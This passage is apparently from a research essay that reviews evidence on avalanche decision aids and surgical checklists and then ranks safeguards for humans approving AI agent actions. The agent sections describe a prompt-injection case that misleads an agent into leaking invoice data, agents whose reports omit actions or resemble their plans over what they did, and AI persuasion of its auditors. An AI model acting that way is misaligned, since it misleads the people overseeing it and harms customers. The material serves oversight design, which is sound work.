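The results depended on the danger rating, but not significantly on the party's training, its type of recreation or the type of slab. All five aids did best at levels 3 and 4, and only the Obvious Clues Method did well at levels 1 and 2. About 20% of the accidents happened at levels 1 and 2, according to an earlier paper by McCammon and Hägeli (2004), *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States*.

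A decision aid could prevent every accident by forbidding all skiing, so its value also depends on how many harmless trips it forbids. Accident records don't include harmless trips, so McCammon and Hägeli instead compared how much terrain each aid left open, using a measure based on slope angle. The NivoTest and the Obvious Clues Method gave skiers more freedom in forest next to dangerous slopes. When they simulated many users, a simple checklist of clues most often gave the best balance of accidents prevented, freedom to travel and ease of use. This is a reasonable way to compare aids, but it can't show how many safe days each would rule out.

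Uttl and two other colleagues illustrated the problem with a joke decision aid. Skiers toss seven coins and stay off the slope if more than four land heads. This happens 23% of the time, so the rule would "prevent" 23% of accidents, even though the tosses are unrelated to the snow, and would also rule out 23% of safe trips. The table compares the coin rule with two invented rules.

| Aid | Accidents prevented | Safe trips forbidden | Risk on each permitted trip, compared with before |
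|---|---|---|---|
| Seven coins | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Strict rule | 75% | 70% | 83% |
| Selective rule | 40% | 5% | 63% |

The strict rule prevents the most accidents, but mainly by keeping people at home. If skiers replaced every forbidden trip with a permitted one, the strict rule would reduce accidents by only 17%, and the selective rule by 37%. Munter's beginner rule may be close to the strict one. Uttl and colleagues argue that, given the usual danger ratings and slope angles in Canada, the beginner rule would keep skiers out of avalanche terrain for most of the winter.

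### Clues that nobody recorded

Many accident reports don't say whether a particular clue was present. Uttl and colleagues criticize McCammon and Hägeli's 2005 report, which also used 751 American accidents, for excluding every accident that lacked the information an aid needed when testing that aid. This left 252 accidents for the Obvious Clues Method and only 115 for the NivoTest, so the aids were tested on different sets of accidents. The criticism probably applies to the 2007 estimates too.

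The information missing from accident records makes a large difference to estimates of how many accidents a checklist would have prevented. According to the Avaluator, a card for skiers that the Canadian Avalanche Association published in 2006, avoiding slopes with five or more clues would have prevented 77% of past accidents. Uttl, McDouall and Mitchell (2012) report in *Evaluating the Avaluator Avalanche Accident Prevention Card 2.0* that a new analysis of American records from the same sources put the figure at 18%. The new analysis treated an unrecorded clue as absent, on the grounds that witnesses are much more likely to mention snow that cracked than snow that didn't.

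McCammon's figures also suggest that 77% is too high for accidents in general. The 715 accidents had an average of about 3.3 recorded clues, so at most about two thirds of them could have had five or more. The 77% could hold for all accidents only if many clues were present but unrecorded.

Another researcher, Gauthier, thought nobody could tell what the gaps meant, and concluded that the true figure for Canadian accidents was between 21% and 80%. That range seems the fairest summary, though Uttl's argument about witnesses supports a figure near the lower end. The publisher replaced the clue count in 2010 with a longer list that includes slope angle, and stopped printing prevention figures.

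### After Canada introduced the card

Even a correct figure would show only what could have happened if every party had carried the card, read the clues accurately and followed the advice. In practice, a party may leave the card in a pocket or miscount the clues because the leader seems relaxed. It may also follow the card's advice on one slope and then choose another that is just as dangerous.

McCammon and Hägeli predicted that the Avaluator would detectably reduce accidents in Canada within three or four seasons. In *Trend Analysis of Canadian Avalanche Accidents*, Uttl, Kibreab and colleagues (2009) counted fatal recreational accidents before and after the card appeared in the winter of 2006–07. There had been an average of 8.1 a season over the previous 11 seasons, and there were 14 in 2007–08 and 16 in 2008–09. If every skier had followed the clue count and it had prevented the estimated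 77% of accidents, there would have been about two a season.

Uttl and colleagues suggest that the card gave skiers false confidence, but two bad winters are weak evidence of this. The study didn't adjust for snow conditions or measure how many people carried the card. Its three-season average of 11 also implies only about three accidents in 2006–07, when thousands of students were already learning to use the card. Someone who looked at that season alone could have concluded that the card was very effective.

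### Who uses the aids

Skiers who use a clue count may not treat the clues as equal. In *Environmental Factors Affecting the Predicted Decisions of Backcountry Skiers*, Furman, Shooter and Tarlen asked students in an avalanche course how likely they were to ski a slope under various conditions. Some clues influenced the students more than others, and slope angle also had a significant effect, though it isn't one of the seven clues. The students may have been right to go beyond the list, since the revised Avaluator gives a slope steeper than 35 degrees two points. But a skier who discounts a clue is no longer using the rule whose results researchers have calculated.

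Experts mostly don't use the aids. In a companion paper, also titled *Avalanche decision-making frameworks*, Landrø, Hetland and colleagues (2020) surveyed 100 guides, forecasters and other professionals who averaged 28 years of backcountry experience.

| Decision aid | Experts who knew it | Experts who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Munter's reduction method | 68 | 9 |
| Avaluator 2.0 | 61 | 10 |
| ALPTRUTH | 27 | 3 |
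| Systematic Snow-cover Diagnosis | 44 | 34 |

The exception, Systematic Snow-cover Diagnosis, has skiers find the most prominent weak layer, test it and work out how it formed, so it organizes an expert's investigation more than it replaces it. The experts considered 38 factors on average, more than any of the aids include. Only 18 experts combined the danger rating with slope angle, while 60 said they used intuition. Asked why they avoided the aids, 29% said the aids oversimplified or didn't fit how they made decisions, 24% found them too limiting, and 18% thought the aids stopped people from thinking for themselves.

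The aids may still help beginners, their main intended users. An expert who can find a weak layer has less need for a rule that ignores such layers. But beginners may not use the aids either. Landrø and colleagues cite a study from the Alps that found limited use among recreational skiers, and note that none of the groups Zweifel interviewed formally used a published aid. Few of the experts taught the aids they knew, except for Systematic Snow-cover Diagnosis.

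A leader's expertise could make this worse. A beginner who sees an admired guide ignore the card may decide that good skiers don't need it, not realizing that the guide investigated more thoroughly instead.

### Whether training changes judgment

*The Impact of Avalanche Education on Risk Perception, Confidence, and Decision-Making* (2022) compared how 184 skiers and snowboarders rated the risk of seven photographed slopes before and after an introductory avalanche course in Montana. The course had four hours of online classes and a six-hour field day. Two of the slopes were safe, two were risky and three were uncertain. The captions gave the slope angle and snow conditions, and the danger rating was always moderate.

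After the course, participants rated the risky and uncertain slopes as more dangerous and the safe ones as less dangerous, and they were less willing to ski the uncertain slopes. They distinguished more sharply between safe and dangerous slopes, which is better than becoming more afraid of all of them.

They also became much more confident in their ratings, including those of the uncertain slopes. Beginners gained the most confidence, and by the end were about as confident as experienced skiers. Among people who saw the same risk in a slope, those who were more confident were more willing to ski it. A ten-hour course could therefore leave beginners overconfident even as it improves their judgment.

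The study had no control group, and participants saw the same photographs twice, so some of the change may have come from practice or from knowing what the teachers wanted. About a third of the 300 people who took the first survey didn't complete the second. The study also measured what people said about photographs, not where they skied afterwards.

In an earlier before-and-after study, Hägeli and Haider tested a course that included the Avaluator. Participants became more confident, and their danger ratings agreed more closely with the clue count. This shows they learned the method, but it's evidence of better judgment only if the clue count is accurate.

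### Teaching people about biases

McCammon doubted that teaching skiers about human factors, such as the heuristic traps, would reduce accidents much by itself. Trained victims had ignored signs as obvious as recent avalanches, so McCammon thought they had enough information but struggled to apply it. McCammon wanted educators to turn what they taught into simple tools that could compete with the traps in speed and convenience. The tools wouldn't have to be perfect, only more accurate than the social cues people otherwise followed.

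Two decades later, McCammon and McNeil's *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents* (2024) examined 240 fatal accidents among American skiers and snowboarders from 1974 to 2024, excluding guided trips. In 56% of the accidents, the party had some formal training, had taken deliberate precautions or had shown some skill at rescue. Such parties made up a growing share of the accidents, and their accidents were increasingly likely to be on the slopes that the forecast rated most dangerous.

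McCammon and McNeil think these skiers used their skills to reach dangerous slopes and overestimated their ability to manage the risk. This fits McCammon's earlier doubts, but the records again include only accidents. As more skiers take courses, more victims will have taken them, even if the courses work. Deaths stayed roughly constant after 1995 while backcountry use grew an estimated eightfold, so the risk to each user seems to have fallen sharply. Better forecasts, rescue equipment and education may all have contributed.

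None of this evidence isolates the effect of teaching people about biases. The Montana course covered decision-making alongside terrain, snow and rescue, so its results can't show which part helped. McCammon's prediction remains plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by giving two groups the same course, adding a lesson on the traps for one group, and recording which slopes both groups skied that winter.

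McCammon and McNeil still recommend addressing overconfidence, but through a procedure rather than a lecture. Before committing to a slope, a group would imagine that the trip had gone wrong and ask why, using ALPTRUTH or another objective measure to assess the danger.

### Checklists in surgery

Surgery provides better evidence about checklists in use, because hospitals record what happens to every patient, including those who come to no harm. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied a 19-item checklist at one hospital in each of eight cities around the world. Teams went through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The items included confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and having team members introduce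 themselves.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger rollout in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
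| Eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, but neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The Ontario study was large enough to rule out anything close to a halving, since its confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase.

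One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. In the international study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the lower-income hospitals, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in the higher-income ones, a drop that could have been due to chance. But complications fell significantly in both groups, so this doesn't easily explain why Ontario's complication rate hardly changed.

The surgeon Lucian Leape proposed another explanation in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Leape suspected many teams weren't really carrying it out, and argued that ticking boxes doesn't prevent complications unless people do what the boxes describe. Teams need time, training and local support to change how they work, and the Ontario study began measuring results soon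 after each hospital's start date.

The international study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. The hospitals also received help with introducing the checklist, so it is hard to separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of that help. Even with that help, teams completed all six safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34% before the checklist.

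## Which avalanche safeguards carry over to approving agent actions

A ski group can drop its plan when the snow looks good, and the surgical teams in the international study skipped steps even with outside help. Software can refuse to run a command until someone completes a check, which makes the check harder to skip, but it can't make that person think. Safeguards that limit damage or collect evidence automatically therefore tend to work better for agents than for skiers, while those that require careful thought about every decision tend to work worse for agents.

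### Limits set before the trip

Ebert and Morreau describe it as current best practice for skiers to agree, while planning a trip, on where they will stop and decide whether to go further. When they plan at home, they aren't facing untracked snow beside an admired leader who wants to ski it. A company can similarly set an agent's permissions before work starts. The agent's reputation is then less likely to influence decisions about particular actions, and the supervisor sees fewer routine requests, which reduces approval fatigue.

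*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such an arrangement on a platform for scientific computing. By default, an agent can change files in the user's project and read logs without confirmation, but it needs confirmation for riskier changes elsewhere. It also needs confirmation every time it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Users who tire of small requests can therefore turn them off and still review the more important workflow submissions.

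Users often remove such limits when they can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Skiers can abandon their limits too, but a company can keep users from removing theirs by letting only an administrator change the permissions for live systems.

Slow checks may be practical if they apply only to actions that nobody can undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analyzed 355,942 actions from 5,851 real coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. Only 1,148 actions (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. But the pattern would probably miss the migration in the billing example, because the command only starts the script that does the deleting.

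A fixed permission can also fail to stop harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a report and asking to send it. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so a rule that checks only those would let the report through.

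One safeguard that doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts the agent is a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a benchmark, and blocking what it flagged reduced the share of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Its developers also wrote the benchmark, so it may do worse on a company's real work.

### A danger checklist for the database request

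The billing agent has written a script to copy every customer's payment details into a new table on the live database and then delete the old table. Suppose that before approving it, the supervisor has to answer four questions about how bad a failure would be. The answers would be the same if an intern had written the script, so a good impression of the agent shouldn't affect them. The agent's record still helps to show how likely the script is to fail.

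| Question | The migration as requested | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company undo it? | No, because the script deletes the old table and nobody has tested the backup | Yes, because the old table stays |
| How far does it reach? | Every customer in the live database | 1% of customers at first |
| What do the agent's credentials allow? | Deleting any table, and the backups too | Reading the old table and writing to the new one |
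| Who outside the company could it hurt? | Any customer whose payment fails | A few customers at first |

A simple rule would be to approve an action if the company can undo it and it can't hurt outsiders. For anything else, the supervisor would ask for a safer version and refuse if there isn't one. Here the supervisor turns down the request as written and asks for the work in stages.

The agent first runs the script on a test copy with invented card numbers. It then copies the payment details into a new table on the live database without deleting anything, and a separate program compares the two tables row by row. The company switches 1% of customers to the new table, waits a few days and switches the rest. The agent's credentials no longer allow deletion, so an engineer deletes the old table a month later.

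The old table is a safe fallback only if the system keeps it up to date. If a customer changes cards after the switch and only the new table records this, going back to the old one would restore the expired card.

The answers could also lead to a plain approval or refusal. If the script were going to run on a test database of invented customers, the supervisor could approve it as it stands. If the live server had so little space that the script had to delete rows as it copied them, and there was no working backup, the supervisor should refuse.

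Nobody has tested this rule, and it would be too strict for some work. When an agent answers customers' emails, every reply goes to an outsider and can't be undone. A company would need to decide how much harm an action could do before the rule applies, and people who trust the agent might argue for a high threshold.

The answers also have to come from a source other than the agent. A supervisor who has only the agent's explanation that the script will run on the test database hasn't verified it. The supervisor can inspect the database connection to see which database it is, and check the access system to see what the credentials allow.

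Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
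| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence statement came from recorded events, not from the agent's account. It included, for example, the fact that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, but not whether sending it broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence could be due to chance, since the interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

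The better displays also had drawbacks. Participants rated the workload at about 43 out of 100 with the consequence statement and 27 with the short description. They also refused more good requests, although the difference was only seven requests out of 120. If the same rates held where 1 request in 100 was harmful, the company would turn down about 19 more good requests for each harmful one it stopped. The real number would probably be lower, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious.

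Over a day with 200 requests, the extra 17 seconds for each would add up to almost an hour. Even ten minutes would be reasonable for an irreversible action that comes up once every few sessions.

Better displays don't always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best display.

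### Exposing a small part first

Skiers cross a suspect slope one at a time so that an avalanche catches only one of them. The party at Castle Peak did not do this where it mattered. The equivalents for an agent are changing a few records first, running the script on a test copy and keeping backups. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favor drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged changes whenever the task allows.

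These precautions reduce how much harm a mistake can do, so they help even when the supervisor is tired or trusts the agent too much. They also work better for agents than for skiers because a supervisor, unlike a skier, can have an action tried on a copy first and restore a backup if something goes wrong.

A small first stage can miss a rare fault, just as one skier may cross a slope safely before the next triggers an avalanche. Suppose the migration would lose 30 rows out of two million, scattered at random. If the company moves 1% of customers first, the chance that any of the lost rows belongs to them is only 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Comparing the full old and new tables would find all 30 missing rows, which is why the supervisor in the example asks for both checks.

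Backups help only if the same mistake can't destroy them. The deletions at Grigorev's school and at PocketOS also destroyed the backups, so a company should keep at least one copy that the agent can't access with its credentials. A backup can't undo a leak of payment details, and a carelessly made test copy can cause one, so the test in the example uses invented card numbers.

None of the research covered here has measured how much staged changes reduce harm from agents, but they depend less on human judgment to be effective than any other safeguard compared here. Developers are also likely to accept them. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

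### Judging before hearing the expert

If each skier judges the slope before the leader speaks, the leader's opinion can't shape those first judgments. A supervisor reviewing a database migration could likewise look at the script and the state of the database, write down how risky the migration seems, and only then read the agent's explanation. This is meant to counter both deference and anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a figure or opinion they saw early.

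The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the interruptions in that study reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

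Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The forcing was least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may be the ones most likely to approve requests without much thought.

Writing down a judgment first doesn't stop people from changing it afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. The final answers reflected the AI's estimate almost as much as the experts' own, whether or not this made them more accurate. The AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure. The experts apparently couldn't tell when to ignore the AI's estimate, though combining two estimates is often sensible.

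The order in which people see the facts and a suggestion still makes some difference. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people read background facts, with a suggested figure shown either before or after them, and then estimated quantities. Those who saw the suggestion first moved 51% of the way from it to the true value, and those who saw it afterwards moved 68%. An approval screen could therefore show the facts about the database above the agent's explanation, which would take the supervisor no extra time.

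Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on AI plans, which are closer to what a supervisor approves. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a step changed, and the rest did both or neither.

People who examined the assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the questions about changes as more helpful. The paper also reports an adjusted analysis in which examining assumptions made people less accurate. That analysis also reverses the raw finding about which tasks people found hardest, so its labels may be swapped.

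Deciding first also fits approval requests imperfectly. A skier can judge a slope before the leader speaks, but an approval request exists only because the agent has already chosen an action. The company can hide the agent's name and explanation from the supervisor, but not the fact that the agent proposed the action. Nobody will write down a judgment for each of 200 requests a day either, so the method is most practical for a few irreversible actions.

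### Warning without recommending

A system can flag a dangerous decision without advising what to do. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment that compared this approach with direct advice among about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only signaled that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

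Players chose better moves when the AI revealed the best one, but afterward, without help, they played worse, making more mistakes and taking longer. One admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Signals that only told players to pay attention helped less immediately but also improved the moves that followed. Expert players got over 70% of the immediate benefit from these attention signals alone, while weaker players gained less.

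An approval system could show a similar signal, such as a notice that a script deletes live data. The chess results suggest the notice would help an experienced database engineer more than a beginner, who might not know what to look for. The signal would also lose its value if it appeared on half of all requests.

The chess AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of signal helps people resist bad advice. Unlike the chess players, a supervisor doesn't usually have to take the next step, so the risk of performing worse afterwards matters most if the agent stops halfway and the supervisor has to finish the migration alone.

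Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues make a related point about chess in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A move is judged best on the assumption that the player will follow it with other strong moves, so recommending it to someone who can't may make the result worse. A supervisor may likewise be better off with a plain migration that the company's engineers could repair than with an ingenious one that only the agent understands.

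### Unsafe until shown safe

Ebert suggests that skiers treat a slope as unsafe until they agree it is safe. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so starting from "safe" makes signs of danger easier to overlook. Ebert concedes that assuming a slope is unsafe slows a group down and can become a nuisance, especially when there is fresh powder.

Under the rule, a supervisor counts a missing answer against the request. In the billing example, nobody had tested the backup, so the supervisor should assume that it doesn't work. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues applies the same idea. It labels each action as allowed, forbidden or unknown, and in the strict setting the researchers tested, it blocks both forbidden and unknown actions.

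The natural safeguard for supervisors who can't recognize the danger is to refuse the request or pass it to a colleague. A checklist is of little help to them if they can't answer its questions. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved approval requests that didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

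Supervisors have to be willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are much less willing to do so when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong. In one experiment, people said they didn't know 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the rate with advice rose only to 7%. A supervisor who has just read a confident explanation may therefore feel able to judge a script they can't read.

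A button labeled "I can't tell", which sends the request to someone else, might make it easier for a supervisor to admit uncertainty. The default of requiring supervisors to establish that an action is safe also has to apply to very few actions. A supervisor who must do this for every edit will either stop the agent from doing useful work or start marking edits as safe without properly checking them.

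### A veto for any reviewer

In some ski groups, one objection is enough to turn everyone back. Ebert and Morreau defend this rule mainly on ethical grounds, because a majority may have no right to take someone onto a dangerous slope against their will. They think a majority vote is usually better for judging whether the slope is safe.

The ethical argument changes for an agent's actions, because the customers who could suffer aren't there to object. A company could give the veto to people who would at least have to deal with the consequences, such as the engineer responsible for the database and someone from customer support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that the person overseeing an agent shouldn't benefit from approving its work. This may be hard to arrange on a small team, where everyone wants the feature finished.

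A veto also makes mistaken refusals more common. If each of five independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of good requests, a veto rule blocks about 23% of good requests, while a majority vote blocks only about 0.1%. A veto therefore makes sense for deleting live data but very little sense for editing a test file.

Reviewers can hide their votes from each other more easily than skiers can. Ebert and Morreau suggest that each skier hand in a red or black card, or that everyone give a thumbs up or down on the count of three. Approval software can hide each vote until everyone has voted. That protects a nervous junior engineer from a manager's influence, but the agent's reputation can still sway the engineer's vote.

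### Asking for reasons

Ebert advises asking how a partner avoids avalanches, which assumes that competent people can usually give good reasons for thinking a slope is safe. Asking helps counter the expert halo among people, because a strong skier who knows little about snow may soon run out of things to say. An agent seldom runs out, and it can produce a fluent, detailed justification for a bad migration as easily as for a good one.

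AI models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, AI models changed people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

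The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching, but it still shifted opinions by roughly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unlimited AI. A company might therefore limit an agent to a 50-word justification, though the researchers changed length and speed together, so the benefit of a word limit alone is unknown.

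These models were instructed to persuade, and a coding agent usually isn't. A supervisor can also check a claim about a database more easily than a claim about immigration policy. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it, and a supervisor who asks for more reasons gives it more opportunity to do so.

An agent's account can also mislead by omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports referred to only about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is useful, since nobody wants a report that lists every file the agent opened. But reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed correction, and the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

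A supervisor should therefore ask for evidence they can check, such as a row count produced by the database, instead of accepting the agent's assertion that "the copy is complete". *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task without help. A reason that takes an hour to verify may only reassure the supervisor.

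### Near misses and planted test cases

Ski groups can talk over a close call at the end of the day, which may stop them from mistaking luck for skill. They have to rely on memory, but an agent's platform can record every command, its result and who approved it.

A company can search these logs for near misses. It can also repeat a decision, which no ski group can do. It could restore the database to its earlier state and run the script again, or send the same request to a second reviewer without naming the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs to find discrepancies.

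Reviews come too late to prevent the action they examine. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that people using current agents typically inspect only the final result. After a deletion, there may be nothing left to inspect. A review can only improve later decisions, and only if someone has time to do it.

If near misses are too rare to learn from, a company can create test cases. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A company could do the same with imitations of dangerous requests, like those in the Claude Code test. That test measured how often people missed a danger, but not whether practice with such imitations makes them better at noticing one.

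The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some evidence that feedback might help people catch more defects. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of tasks. They then saw how their programs had performed, including the effects of defects they had missed, and fixed 51% in the second round. They seemed to choose better checks and interpret the results better, though they didn't check more often. The study had no group without feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement. Participants stayed almost as confident as before.

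Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect rather than finding it, but a supervisor with ten seconds per request still has little chance of finding one.

Planted cases are better at measuring a team than an individual. If one supervisor gets a test each week and catches six of ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If 20 supervisors together catch 120 of 200, their average rate is probably between 53% and 67%. The company should be cautious about punishing anyone over a few tests.

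Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of improving what it is meant to track. For example, a supervisor could learn to recognize the imitation cases and still approve the real ones.

Regulators may face a similar choice between paperwork and testing. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses how to check the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that supervisors know about their tendency to overtrust AI and have a stop button. The alternative is to give supervisors faulty outputs and see whether they intervene. This costs more, but it could catch a supervisor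 who knows about overtrust and would still approve the migration.

### Ranking the safeguards

The ranking below weighs evidence and fit together. The order in the middle is uncertain, and one good experiment could change it.

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | Fit with approving agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test copies, staged changes and separate backups | Little direct testing, but they limit harm even when the supervisor is wrong | Very good, except for leaks and other harm that nobody can undo |
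| 2 | Permissions fixed in advance | Moderate, since blocking flagged actions prevented most unsafe effects in a benchmark | Very good, if supervisors can't loosen them during the task |
| 3 | A danger checklist based on recorded events | Moderate, from one small experiment with a similar display | Good for rare and serious requests |
| 4 | Near-miss reviews and planted test cases | Limited, since the improvement after feedback had no control group | Good, because logs are complete and tests are repeatable |
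| 5 | Signals to pay attention | Moderate in chess, untested for approvals | Good for skilled supervisors, if the signals are rare |
| 6 | Judging before hearing the expert | Several experiments with mixed results | Fair, but too slow for routine requests |
| 7 | Treating an action as unsafe until shown safe | Indirect | Fair, for irreversible actions only |
| 8 | A veto for any reviewer | Mostly theoretical | Fair, if the reviewers really look |
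| 9 | Asking the agent for reasons | Weak, and it could backfire | Poor, unless the reasons are easy to check |
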